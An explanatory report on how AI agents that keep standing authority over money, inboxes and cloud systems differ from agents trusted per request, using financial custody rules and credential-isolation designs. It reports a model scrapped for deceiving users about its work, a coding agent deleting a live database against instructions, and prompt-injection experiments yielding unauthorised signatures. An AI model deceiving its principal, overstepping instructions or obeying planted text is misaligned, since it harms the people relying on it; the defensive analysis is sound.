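# Per-Interaction and Custodial Trust in Long-Running AI Agents

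## What changes when an agent keeps authority between requests

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or accounts, such as sending an email, booking a flight, paying an invoice or restarting a server. A plain chatbot only answers in text. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The operator is the person or company that runs the agent and can change or stop it. With a consumer product, the subscriber is usually the principal and the company that sells the subscription is the operator. A firm that runs its own agent to pay its own suppliers is both.

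An agent needs a credential to act on an account or service. A credential is a password, key or token that gives its holder access. Some credentials work for a single transaction, while others carry a standing permission, which lets the holder act repeatedly without new approval until the permission expires or somebody withdraws it.

Per-interaction trust means relying on an agent for one request, with the agent's authority ending when the request does. Custodial trust means relying on an agent that keeps power over something of value between requests. Suppose someone asks an agent to compare insurance quotes, then approves the purchase of one policy. She is relying on the agent for that request only. If she leaves the agent connected to her bank account with instructions to renew her policies as they fall due, the trust is custodial.

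The distinction is analytical, and neither term is settled in AI research or law. An agent can hold custodial authority in this sense without meeting any legal test for custody. The vocabulary comes from finance, where banks, brokers and trustees hold other people's property under rules about separation, record-keeping and inspection. A person granting authority to an agent can borrow tests and designs from those rules, but lawmakers wrote them for people and institutions, and some fit software badly.

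### Entrusting something and relying on an answer

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier notes that she cannot always guard her stamp collection or take her rubber tree on her travels, so other people must sometimes have custody of them. From such cases she builds a three-place account of trust, in which A trusts B with a valued thing, C, and B has some discretion in looking after it. For an AI agent, C might be an inbox, a company card or a customer database.

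Relying on an agent's answer involves much less than entrusting something to it. A user who asks whether a fare is refundable may get a wrong reply and lose money by acting on it, but the user still decides whether to act and can check the airline's terms first. Entrusting puts the valued thing itself within the agent's reach. Baier thinks this is unavoidable, because anyone in a position to take care of a thing is also in a position to damage it. For example, an agent needs the power to send mail to handle someone's correspondence, and that same power lets it send a disastrous message.

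Trusted agents need discretion because instructions can't cover every case. Baier argues, in reply to a reader's objection, that even a child sent to post a letter has some discretion. Mailboxes in Washington were sealed on Inauguration Day, and a parent trusts the child to bring the letter home in such a case and not leave it on the ledge. Discretion also has limits. In another of Baier's examples, a babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind his intentions. She writes that normal people can pick up the cues that mark the limits of what they have been given to look after. A principal cannot assume that an AI agent will do the same, which is one reason to write the limits down.

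Baier sees the special danger in this relation as "not yet noticed harm". A plumber or surgeon who does bad work can pass it off as honest judgment, keep the customer's trust, and so get the chance to do more damage. The more discretion the trusted party has, the harder it is to tell when trust has failed.

Baier's account fits AI agents imperfectly. She holds that trust, unlike mere reliance, depends on the trusted party's good will. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he slept in, but not betrayed. Whether an AI agent has good will is disputed, and custodial trust as defined above does not require it. The operator is an easier case, since Baier counts firms among the parties that people can trust. The other difficulty is how trust begins. Granting a credential is a deliberate act, but *Baier's Hume*, a later study of her work, points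 out that she refuses to build trust out of voluntary acts, consciously acknowledged risks or deliberately imposed controls. Her analysis is therefore a better guide to what a principal hands over than to how the principal should control it.

### Four differences that come with time

An agent that keeps its authority between requests can use it when nobody has asked for anything. For example, a user might connect a calendar and an email account in October to arrange one trip, and leave them connected. In March the trip is over, but the agent can still use both accounts, and so can anyone who hijacks it, for instance by planting instructions in a message it will read.

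Errors also accumulate. If an agent gets one act in a hundred wrong and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error over 300 acts is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The odds are the same for 300 separate requests, but the two kinds of trust differ in whether anyone checks each result before the next act begins. If an agent with standing authority saves the wrong bank details for a supplier in January, it will use them again in February and March, so its errors are no longer independent.

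Meanwhile, the agent and its circumstances change. Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, learn continuously from feedback and pick up their users' preferences and ways of thinking, according to OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026). An agent in its third month may therefore handle a task differently than it did when its user was still watching closely. An operator can also replace the underlying model while leaving every permission in place. Staff leave, prices move and contracts end, so an instruction that was sensible in spring may be harmful by autumn.

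Finally, harm continues until somebody detects it. The useful quantity is exposure, the most that can be lost between the first wrong act and the moment the agent is stopped. For an agent that spends money at a capped rate, it is roughly

exposure = maximum spending per day × (days until someone notices + days needed to stop the agent).

If an agent can spend up to $200 a day and its owner reads the statement every 30 days, it could misspend about $6,000 before the owner notices, even if the owner can then stop it instantly. Reading the statement daily cuts that to about $200 under the same cap. The agent's own account of its work is weak protection. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer, notes that OpenAI had just scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived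 users about what it had and had not done. Dots launched on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as much better aligned.

### ChatGPT Wallet now and later

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, shows how one product can move from per-interaction trust to custodial trust. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa so that its agents could pay for things. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that both hides users' card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase.

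*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the steps in a purchase. The user adds a card once. When a Dot has found something to buy, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed. The payment network issues a payment token only after that record is created. The token substitutes for the card and has its own number, security code and expiry date. Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details.

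This is per-interaction trust. The card stays on file between purchases, but the Dot has no power to charge it, and approval for one purchase doesn't carry over to the next. *Delegate payment*, a technical specification from agenticcommerce.dev, includes an example of such a narrow grant. The "one_time" allowance in its sample request is limited to one merchant and one checkout session, and sets a maximum amount and an expiry time, so the agent can't use it again after that checkout is complete.

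OpenAI expects that users will eventually "delegate purchases entirely to their agent", approving them in advance within parameters such as spending limits, purchase categories or time periods. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes the company's statement, and Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports the same expectation.

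A user who approves groceries up to $150 a week for sixteen weeks places custodial trust in the agent. The agent, the card and the payment network could all be the same as before, but the agent could now spend on days when the user approves nothing. It would choose the shop, the goods and the time of purchase, and it could place a second bad order before anyone checked the first. If the weekly limit holds, the agent could spend at most $2,400 in total.

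"Per-interaction" and "custodial" describe trust over a particular authority, not a whole product. A Dot that needs a fingerprint to buy a kettle may have had access to its user's inbox for two months. Someone judging the arrangement has to assess each C separately, and may find per-interaction trust over the card and custodial trust over the mail.

### What agents hold in late 2026

Personal agents mostly hold access to accounts. Each of OpenAI's Dots has its own computer in the cloud, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Dots are also due to get their own email addresses. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that using a Dot on a personal account at first required the Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month. OpenAI opened Dots to the $20 tier on 2 December. Forlini (2026) describes this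 move in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* as part of the company's competition with Meta's agent.

OpenAI's announcement of that change, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, presents Dots as assistants for "ongoing responsibilities". A Dot might notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill, or see that a television bought weeks earlier has dropped in price and start a refund request once the user approves. Newton's Dot turned down a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions and helped complete an insurance broker's document after finding the lease and checking budget files. These tasks involved no payments, but they all required access to things he would not want a stranger to read. Access to an inbox can also open other accounts, because many services send password-reset links there.

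Muse, Meta's rival agent, is free, and Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. Muse can join a user's private computer network as a separate member through the networking service Tailscale. But outside services can block an agent even when its principal has authorized it. Steele notes that Amazon moved almost immediately to block Muse from shopping on its site, and Constantin says the financial firms Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking AI agents too.

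Businesses have gone further by letting agents spend money without approval for each transaction. In August 2026 the financial technology company Mercury introduced Agent Cards, virtual cards that a person creates and an agent then uses. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the company issuing the card to its agent sets the budget, eligible merchants and spending categories, and that the agent cannot raise its own limit. Mercury's chief executive, Immad Akhund, said that customers had already been issuing ordinary virtual cards to agents by hand. Custodial trust was therefore in use before Mercury released a product designed for it. In September the payments company Ant International introduced a business account that an agent can hold. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that Ant verifies which agent is using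 the account and monitors its activity in real time, and that the business can intervene.

Authority over computer systems can matter as much as authority over money. An agent with an administrator's credential for a company's cloud services may be able to create and delete servers, copy databases and change other people's access. A spending limit does little to restrict these actions, since deleting something costs nothing. If the agent can also create new credentials, those may still work after the company withdraws the original. OpenAI advertised debugging computer systems as one of the tasks for Dots at launch, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, wanted his Dot to update a script on a small home server while he worked elsewhere on a laptop. He first had to connect to the server remotely and authorise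 the Dot from that machine, which he considered a defect of the product, though a security officer might consider it a safeguard.

### The case for delegating

Voorhees's complaint has merit, because having to approve every act removes much of what people want from an agent, which is to get work done while they attend to something else. Until wallet tools appeared, ordinary consumers could have their agents explore options and fetch prices but not buy anything, as an engineer at the payments company MoonPay told Fortune (2026) in July. Wallet only partly closes that gap because it checks each purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that an agent which needs approval each time is "a faster checkout button, not an agent", and that approval will and should move from the transaction to the instruction. Some uses rule out individual approval.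 Ant's system lets agents pay each other as little as $0.000001, and no person could sensibly review payments that small one at a time.

Frequent approval may also protect less than it seems to. Someone who has approved forty correct purchases has little reason to read the forty-first carefully, and the fingerprint then confirms little more than who is holding the phone. Permissions can also widen without the user much noticing. A new Dot starts with little access and asks for more as tasks require it. Voorhees found that these requests felt natural and let him get comfortable with expanding what it could do. That is one reviewer's experience over a few days, but it resembles Baier's description of trust as something that often has no definite beginning and grows up slowly.

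Even a careless approval has one advantage over a standing permission, because it authorises only one purchase and the agent must then stop. Wagman wants instructions to record the user's priorities and the conditions under which the agent must come back and ask, and she does not argue for open-ended authority. She regards the question of who pays for an authorised but mistaken purchase as unsolved. A principal can also divide the authority, for example by letting an agent reorder printer paper unsupervised but requiring fresh approval for anything large or hard to undo.

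## Working out whether an agent has custody

A principal who wants to leave small matters to an agent but approve large ones must first work out what each permission allows. A button marked "connect your bank" could let an agent only read the balance, or let it empty the account. Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. An investment adviser usually leaves a client's money at a bank or broker and sends instructions about it, so regulators had to decide when the power to send instructions amounts to custody.

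### Authority without possession

In the US, the test for whether an investment adviser has custody is in rule 206(4)-2 under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, known as the custody rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the first version in 1962 and added a definition of custody in 2003. An adviser has custody by holding a client's funds or securities or by "having any authority to obtain possession of them" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2007). This includes any arrangement that lets the adviser withdraw assets by instructing the custodian, the institution that holds them.

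The word "any" makes the definition broad enough that an adviser who could withdraw money has custody even if she has never done so. A definition limited to possession would miss nearly all of the power AI agents have, because they seldom hold anything themselves. The money stays at the bank, the mail stays on the mail provider's server, and the customer database stays with a cloud company.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) makes it a fraudulent, deceptive or manipulative act for a registered adviser to have custody of client assets unless a qualified custodian, usually a bank or broker, maintains them. The custodian must keep the assets in a separate account under each client's name or in accounts that contain only clients' assets. An independent accountant must generally also carry out a surprise examination. SEC staff (2017) told an industry association in a letter that the rule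 is meant to protect clients against loss, misuse and misappropriation, and against the adviser's insolvency.

The rule has little legal reach over AI agents. It binds only investment advisers who are registered with the SEC or required to register, and it covers only funds and securities. An adviser presumably could not avoid it by having software send the instructions. But the rule does not apply to a household that gives an agent its bank login. The household can use its definition of custody only to spot power that it might otherwise overlook.

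### Passwords and transfers

The definition is short, and advisers have asked the SEC's staff many questions about what it covers. The answers are in *Staff Responses to Questions About the Custody Rule* (2017), which the SEC's Division of Investment Management has updated several times. They are the staff's views about investment advisers, and the Commission has neither approved nor disapproved them. They were not written with AI agents in mind.

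In answer II.6, the staff discuss an adviser who has the ID and password for a client's pension account in order to rebalance its investments. They say the adviser has custody if the password also lets the adviser withdraw money or securities, or transfer them to an account that is not in the client's name. Why the client shared the password doesn't matter. The same reasoning applies to an agent that receives a full banking login to sort last month's spending into categories, because it could also make payments.

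The staff do not count limited authority to transfer money between a client's own accounts as custody if the client has authorised the transfers in writing and the sending custodian has a copy (II.4). The authorisation must identify the receiving institution and give the names and numbers of both accounts, so that the sending custodian has a record that both belong to the client. If both accounts are at the same custodian, the authorisation does not need these details because the custodian already has them.

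An adviser may also have authority to tell the custodian to send money to the client's address of record (II.5.A). This is not custody if the client has granted the authority in writing, the custodian has a copy, and the adviser cannot open an account for the client or change the address. Without those last two limits, an adviser could redirect a payment and still describe it as a payment to the client.

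A related answer (II.5.B) relaxes the ban by letting the adviser change the address if she reasonably believes that the custodian will send a notice of the change to the old one. The client then gets a warning at an address the adviser has not altered. This protection is weaker against an agent that reads its principal's email, because the warning may arrive in the inbox the agent manages. To serve the same purpose, the notice has to go somewhere the agent cannot read or delete it, such as the principal's phone.

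In all these cases the staff's concern is whether the money can end up with somebody else. An agent that moves spare cash from a current account to a savings account each Friday passes that test if the bank has a fixed record of both accounts and the agent cannot add a third. It can still do damage if it moves too much the day before a mortgage payment, because the payment fails and the principal may owe a fee. The staff's answers cover whether an adviser could take the money, and they give no assurance that an adviser who could not take it will handle it sensibly.

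### Authority that nobody meant to give

An adviser can acquire custody through a contract she has never seen. In February 2017 the SEC's staff warned that an agreement between a client and a custodian might let the adviser instruct the custodian to pay out money, even if the adviser was not a party to it and did not want the power. The staff called this inadvertent custody.

The Investment Adviser Association's *IAA Joint Letter on the February 2017 SEC Guidance on Inadvertent Custody* sets out the industry's objection that an adviser's own management agreement limits what she may do, so advisers in this position had concluded that they did not have custody. In June 2018 the staff offered partial relief (II.11). An adviser need not comply with the rule for an account if inadvertent custody would be the only reason to do so, she has no copy of the custodial agreement, and she neither knows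 nor has reason to know that it would give her such power. An adviser who recommended, requested or required the custodian cannot use this relief.

AI agents raise the same problem whenever their instructions and permissions differ. A business might tell an agent only to read supplier invoices, but connect it with a token that also permits sending mail and deleting files. The instructions resemble the management agreement, and the permission recorded by the mail service resembles the custodial agreement. The industry's argument has some force for advisers, who understand their contracts and can lose their careers for breaking them, but much less for an agent, which may misread its instructions or follow new ones that an attacker has planted in an invoice. Working out whether an agent has custody therefore means examining the permission recorded by the service.

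The staff's relief for ignorance does not carry over to agents either. It is a sensible way to decide which advisers to pursue, because an adviser cannot easily comply with duties triggered by a document she has never read. But it does not help a principal estimate exposure, because a token can delete files whether or not anyone knew it could. Operators have an even weaker claim to ignorance, since an operator that designs the connection and chooses which permissions to request looks more like the adviser who required a particular custodian.

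### Standing payment instructions

Clients often want an adviser to pay somebody else from time to time, such as a child at university or a building contractor. The client usually gives the custodian a standing letter of authorisation, instructing it to accept the adviser's directions to pay a named third party. In February 2017 the Investment Adviser Association asked the SEC's staff to confirm that an adviser acting under such a letter did not have custody. It pointed out that the client chooses the payee and can change or revoke the arrangement, and that the adviser acts only as the client's agent within the terms of the letter.

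The SEC staff disagreed, reasoning that an adviser with power to dispose of a client's money "for any purpose other than authorized trading" has access to it. The definition of custody expressly covers withdrawals that a custodian makes on the adviser's instruction. The adviser still has the power to make the payments even though the client has authorized them in writing. The staff did agree not to recommend enforcement action against an adviser who went without a surprise examination under such a letter, if the arrangement met seven conditions.

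Under a footnote to the letter, an arrangement does not amount to custody if the adviser has no discretion over "the amount, payee, and timing of transfers". The safer reading is that the client must fix all three, not just one. The letter's seven conditions prevent the adviser from changing the payee and allow for transfers on a set schedule, yet the staff treated arrangements of this kind as custody.

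A gym membership that costs $40 on the first of every month meets the footnote's test. An electricity bill is harder to classify because the amount changes, although the payee and date are fixed. Under the staff's answer on advisory fees (III.1), an adviser does not have custody if the client has told an independent custodian to deduct the fee each quarter and the custodian calculates it from the contract without a bill from the adviser. By analogy, an agent does not have custody if the electricity company bills the bank directly and the bank pays. If the agent reads the bill and tells the bank how much to pay, the agent controls the amount, and a forged bill could make it pay too much.

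A user might one day approve a weekly grocery allowance of $150 through ChatGPT Wallet. The agent would clearly have custody of that money, because it would choose the shop, the amount and the day. The cap would limit how much the agent could misspend, but the agent would still decide how to spend the money within it.

The footnote leaves out the harm an agent with no discretion can cause by failing to send a payment. A missed premium, for example, can end an insurance policy. The custody rule mainly addresses assets that are transferred when they shouldn't be. If all of a payment's terms are fixed, the principal can set up a standing order at the bank instead of giving the agent permission to make payments.

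### Trading and the SEC's 2026 proposal

The staff's phrase about authorised trading excludes a lot from the definition of custody. An adviser who may buy and sell within a client's account, but not withdraw anything from it, does not have custody merely because she trades. This exception is sensible when each trade swaps one asset for another of similar value and both stay in the client's name. It is less clearly sensible when the money and the asset do not change hands at the same time. The Investment Adviser Association's joint letter acknowledges that many clients authorise such trades.

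In February 2023 the SEC's commissioners voted 4–1 to propose a replacement rule that would have dropped the exception and counted discretionary trading as custody. According to *SEC Proposes Amendments to the Custody Rule*, a summary by the law firm Katten, the proposal would also have extended the rule beyond funds and securities to any client assets in an adviser's custody. The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, according to AIMA, a trade association for hedge funds and other alternative investment managers.

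The subject came up again in the SEC's regulatory agenda in July 2026. Bressler's *Custody Rule or Perhaps the Safeguarding Rule Is Back* (2026), another law firm's alert, told advisers to pay attention even if they had never claimed custody. Paul Hastings' *SEC Submits Custody Rule Amendments* reports that the SEC sent a new proposal to the White House for review on 25 August.

The SEC published the proposal on 1 October 2026 (Newsfile, 2026). The public can comment until 7 December, according to PolicyRisk's digest of regulatory notices, *SEC Extends Broker Custody Form Filing Forever*. The proposal is not yet law, so the existing definition and the staff's answers still apply.

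The new proposal reverses the 2023 approach to trading. Shaw (2026), in *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading*, reports that the proposal is meant to let advisers trade at their discretion without triggering the custody requirements.

Most of the publicity has concerned crypto assets. Whoever has the private key to a crypto asset can transfer it, so authority and possession are almost the same thing. Asset Servicing Times' *US SEC proposes amendments for custody of cryptoassets rules* quotes the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, as saying that the proposal would give advisers "a compliant pathway where none existed before". *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* (2026) explains that qualified custodians may not be able to handle a new crypto asset until many months after its launch. In limited circumstances the SEC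 would therefore let advisers hold clients' keys themselves. The proposal calls this "self-custody", meaning custody by the adviser rather than the client.

Bureaucracy Times' *Self-Custody, Provided It Isn't Yours* (2026), a critical commentary by a bitcoin owner, goes through the details. An adviser would count as having self-custody even if she held only a portion of the keys. She would have to determine in writing, at the start and every quarter, that no qualified custodian was available. Two people would have to authorise each transaction, and each client's coins would need addresses that no other client used. The SEC estimates that self-custody would cost each adviser about $434,000 a year, which gives some idea of the cost of careful custody without an independent institution.

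The SEC also considered letting the client keep one necessary share of the key, so that the adviser could not move the assets without the client's agreement. It recognised that this would reduce the risk of unauthorised transfers, but its proposed rule bars advisers from sharing key material with clients, partly because a client who lost a share could lose the asset for good. Bureaucracy Times objects more strongly to another of the SEC's reasons, that waiting for a client's approval could slow down an adviser who trades often, because it regards this as a drawback for the adviser's strategy and not a danger to the client's coins.

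The proposal's most useful detail for agents is its treatment of partial keys. An agent that holds one of two necessary keys cannot take the asset alone, but if it withholds or loses its key, the principal may be unable to reach the asset. A principal who checks only whether the agent can spend the asset alone will miss that power.

### The UK's rules on mandates

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority treats controlling client assets separately from holding them. Chapter 8 of its Client Assets Sourcebook (CASS 8) covers mandates. In outline, a firm has a mandate when a client has given it a lasting means of controlling the client's assets or liabilities, which the firm can use without involving the client again. A stored authority to collect money from a client's bank account is a typical example, even if the firm never holds the money in its own account.

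CASS 8 includes the power to make a client owe money, which is a helpful addition to the American test. A cloud agent that can start new servers may have no access to its principal's bank account, but it can run up a bill that the principal has to pay. Checking only for the power to withdraw money would miss this.

A firm with mandates must also keep an up-to-date list of them, including any conditions the client or the firm's managers have placed on their use. It must also record the transactions it carries out under each mandate. A principal can keep a similar list of an agent's permissions without much effort. For each permission, it might show the account, what the agent can do there, the limits, the expiry date and the person who can cancel it. Many people who have connected an agent to a dozen apps could not write such a list from memory.

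### A procedure for classifying permissions

The American and British rules suggest a procedure that a principal can follow for each credential before handing it over.

1. Look up what the credential permits in the settings of the service that issued it. The agent's instructions and the operator's marketing are not reliable guides to this.
2. Check whether the permission outlasts the request. A payment token that works for one checkout supports only per-interaction trust, however much it can spend.
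3. Find out whether the agent can move anything of value out of the principal's name, destroy it, block access to it or create a debt.
4. For payments, establish who fixes the amount, the payee and the timing. If the agent can change the record that fixes one of them, treat that item as the agent's choice.
5. Trace what else the credential can open. It may reset other passwords, create new credentials or give access to files in which somebody has stored a key.
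6. Enter the result in a list, and repeat the exercise when the service, the agent or its task changes.

The table applies the procedure to eight common permissions and assumes that each one lasts beyond a single request. The middle column shows how the rule and the staff's answers treat an investment adviser with that permission. The last column gives a judgment about AI agents, which has no legal force. The last two rows extend the custody rule by analogy, because it does not cover email accounts or business data.

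| Permission | Held by an investment adviser | Held by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing a balance | No custody | No power over the money, but lasting access to private information |
| Trading inside an account | No custody, if the authority covers trading only | Custodial trust, because bad trades can lose most of the account's value |
| Moving money between the client's own named accounts | No custody, if the client has authorised it in writing and the sending custodian can identify both accounts | Limited custodial trust: the agent can cause fees or missed payments but cannot pay anyone else |
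| A fixed payment to a fixed payee on a fixed date | No custody | Very little trust, and a standing order at the bank would remove even that |
| Variable payments to listed payees | Custody | Custodial trust up to whatever limit the bank enforces |
| A full password | Custody, if it allows withdrawals or transfers to other people | Custodial trust over everything the password opens |
| An inbox that receives password resets | Outside the rule | By analogy, custody of every account that the inbox alone can reset |
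| A cloud token that can delete data | Outside the rule | By analogy, custody of the data and of any backups within the token's reach |

The two columns differ most on trading. An agent with authority only to trade cannot send a client's savings to a stranger, but it can put them all into one worthless stock. Advisers owe their clients a separate legal duty of care and loyalty in choosing investments, so the custody rule does not need to cover bad investments. An AI agent owes no such duty itself, and its operator may promise little in the terms of service. A principal should therefore treat trading authority as custodial, even though an adviser with the same authority would not have custody.

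A view-only connection, where a bank offers one, is the safest of the eight. Some firms, such as Schwab and JPMorgan, block agents, but this protects the account only if the customer accepts the block. A customer who responds by giving the agent a full password grants one of the broadest permissions in the table instead of the narrow access first requested.

### Inboxes and cloud tokens

An agent with access to an inbox can take control of other accounts in a few steps. For example, the agent, or someone who has hijacked it, opens a shop's login page and clicks "forgot password". The shop emails a link, which the agent uses to choose a new password and sign in. It now has the kind of access that the staff's answer on passwords describes, although the principal never shared a password with it. If the shop keeps a payment card on file, the agent may also be able to spend money.

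Many banks require more than an emailed link to reset a password. If the bank also sends a code to the customer's phone, an agent that can read only email can't complete the reset. The principal can check this by requesting a reset for each important account and noting what the service requires. Accounts that require only the email belong on the list of things the agent can control.

Cloud tokens depart further from the financial rule, because an agent can use one to delete a database without anyone gaining possession of it. The principal's loss can still be as complete as in a theft, and perhaps harder to repair, since money is replaceable but customer records may exist in only one place. An agent's power to destroy assets therefore deserves as much attention as its power to take them.

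In the best-known case, from July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of a project that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it still had the access to make them. Replit responded by separating its customers' development databases from their live ones, so that an agent working on the development copy could make the same mistake without destroying live records.

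Backups need the same check. If an agent's token can delete both a database and its backups, the principal has in effect given the agent custody of every copy. A backup protects the data only if it is controlled by a different credential that the agent can't use or find in a file.

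## Choosing who holds the assets and keys

Once a principal knows which permissions give an agent custody, the principal next decides where to keep the asset and the credential that controls it. Principals usually give the agent the credential. As Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) explain in *CapSeal*, the credential typically sits in a file or setting that the agent can read, so the agent can reveal it as well as use it. Banks have long faced a similar risk from their employees, and bank regulation offers some ways to reduce it.

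### Joint control, separation and an outside custodian

*Custody of fiduciary assets* (12 CFR 9.13, 1996) sets out how US national banks must keep property they manage for other people, for example as the trustee of a family trust. The bank must put the assets under the joint custody or control of at least two officers or employees designated by its board. It must keep the assets separate from its own. Except for pooled funds, it must also keep each client's account separate from all others or identify the investments as the property of a particular account.

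Under joint control, an employee who wants to steal bonds, or who has confused one client's instructions with another's, cannot act without a colleague's agreement. This protection is much weaker if the two collude or if they both believe the same forged letter.

If a bank keeps clients' property separate from its own, managers who are short of cash can't treat that property as the bank's, and creditors have a harder time claiming it if the bank fails. Keeping clients' accounts separate from each other prevents one client's money from covering another's loss. But neither kind of separation stops two authorised employees from sending the right client's money to the wrong person.

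Both problems arise with AI agents. A hijacked agent with sole control of an account resembles the dishonest employee. An operator has a separation problem if it pools its customers' prepaid balances or runs all their agents on one credential.

The SEC's custody rule requires investment advisers to keep client assets with a qualified custodian, an outside institution that keeps its own records. When the SEC introduced this requirement, it excused advisers from sending account statements if the custodian sent them directly to clients. An adviser who invents profits would then have to falsify the custodian's statements too. The custodian offers less protection against a harmful instruction that is within the adviser's authority, because its job is to carry out such instructions.

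An AI agent's principal usually already has an outside custodian, such as a bank or a cloud company. The harder decision is where to keep the credential that lets the agent give that custodian instructions.

### A separate service for credentials

One solution is a credential service, a program that holds the key and uses it on the agent's behalf. When the agent asks to read a file from a company's code repository, for example, the service checks the request against its rules, attaches the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. The payment tokens in ChatGPT Wallet likewise keep the real card number away from the agent.

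*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare, puts a small helper program beside each agent to hold its keys, after an audit found keys scattered through startup scripts and configuration files. The helper also restricts where requests can go, how large they can be and how often the agent can make them. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026) runs outside the agent's machine and holds the rules as well as the keys. This is safer because an agent that can edit the list of permitted requests can add any request to it.

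Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a credential service that their own company makes. They ran 16 probes from inside the agent's environment, looking for the key in files, settings and outgoing requests and trying to get the service to send it to unrelated sites. The agent could make an authenticated request to GitHub, but none of the probes exposed the key. The test was small, and they describe it as a functional check, not a certification.

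A hijacked agent can still ask the service for anything the service allows. If the connection permits deleting files, the hijacker can delete them without seeing the key. Kenney and colleagues rated the danger of an overly powerful connection at 20 out of 25 without their service and 15 with it, by their own judgment. The service mainly prevents the hijacker from copying the key and using it elsewhere after the principal shuts the agent down.

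### An account in the principal's name

The asset should normally stay in the principal's account, with a separate credential for the agent. If the operator holds the money in its own name and then fails, the principal may have to claim it back as a creditor.

Sharing the principal's login is a poor way to give an agent access to an account. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, compare it to giving a friend your personal entry code for a nightclub. You can't shut the friend out without changing your own code, and the club can't tell which of you came in. They call sharing a login impersonation, and use "delegation" only for access that the owner can revoke separately and trace to whoever used it.

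The tracing problem gets worse as the number of agents grows. In Deville's *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale*, a hypothetical company of 100 employees starts 3,000 agent instances a day. If an agent publishes private data through an employee's account, the log shows only the employee's name. Revoking the shared credential might stop that agent, but it would also stop every other agent that uses the credential.

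A hijacked agent with its own credential can still give any instruction the credential permits. The bank receives a valid request from an authorised agent, so it has little reason to refuse.

### Programmable accounts and split keys

Blockchains need more care because the private key alone controls an ordinary account, and no bank or anyone else can reverse a completed transfer. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a review of 317 works on connecting agents to blockchains, describes two ways to avoid depending on a single key.

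In a programmable account, a program on the blockchain controls the assets and checks each instruction against rules the owner has set. The ERC-4337 standard supports such accounts. The owner could keep a master key and give the agent a key that the account accepts only for certain actions, so that the program does some of a custodian's work.

A hijacked agent could do whatever the weaker key permits, and any resulting loss would be final. Even an agent that can only exchange one currency for another at an approved market could accept a terrible price. Algithami also notes that other traders can see pending transactions and profit by trading ahead of them, so a careless trade can be costly even without hijacking. The program that enforces the rules may also have flaws.

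The other method splits signing power among several parties. For example, a principal, an agent and an independent firm might each hold one share of a key, and any two shares would be enough to sign. This is the closest technical counterpart to a bank's joint control. A hijacked agent could not move the assets alone, but it could propose bad payments that another party might sign.

Requiring two of the three shares also prevents the agent from locking the principal out by withholding its own, because the principal and the independent firm can act without it. The parties have to be separate in practice. If one operator runs two of the three signers, a single break-in may give an attacker both shares. A co-signer that approves every correctly formatted request adds almost no protection.

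### Keys in protected hardware

A hardware keystore is a chip or device that creates a private key and signs with it internally. Other software receives the signature but can't read or copy the key. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) built a system that lets an agent use one. They developed it mainly on software that imitates a keystore, then confirmed that it worked with a real security chip.

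In their experiments, confining the key to the keystore did not prevent unauthorised signatures. They planted instructions in material the agents would read, telling the agents to sign the wrong document. With no other protection, three AI models produced an unauthorised signature in 18 of 108 trials, because the keystore could not distinguish the owner's request from an attacker's. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem: a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

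The full system adds a fixed check. Before the agent reads anything, the owner registers a digital fingerprint of the exact document to be signed, and the system refuses to sign anything else. With this check on, none of the 108 attacks succeeded. A hijacked agent could still get the approved document signed, perhaps at a bad moment. Sambrook and Sovio suggest the same principle could protect payments if the owner commits to an amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice.

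*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a related design in which hardware holds the keys, a person signs the mandates, and, where needed, a person approves each action.

### Standing delegation in AgentBound

All these arrangements need a way to renew an agent's authority when it works for months without supervision. Kaul, Lan and Gupta proposed one in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (June 2026), as part of a framework called AgentBound. They divide the agent's authority into two levels.

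The owner first signs a standing delegation. It identifies the agent and sets the widest scope the agent may ever have, how often it will run and a final expiry date. The agent can't act on the standing delegation alone. At the start of each cycle, a central service uses it to issue a short-lived task permission, which can be narrower than the standing delegation but never wider. The task permission also refers to the latest version of the owner's rules, which AgentBound calls a constitution.

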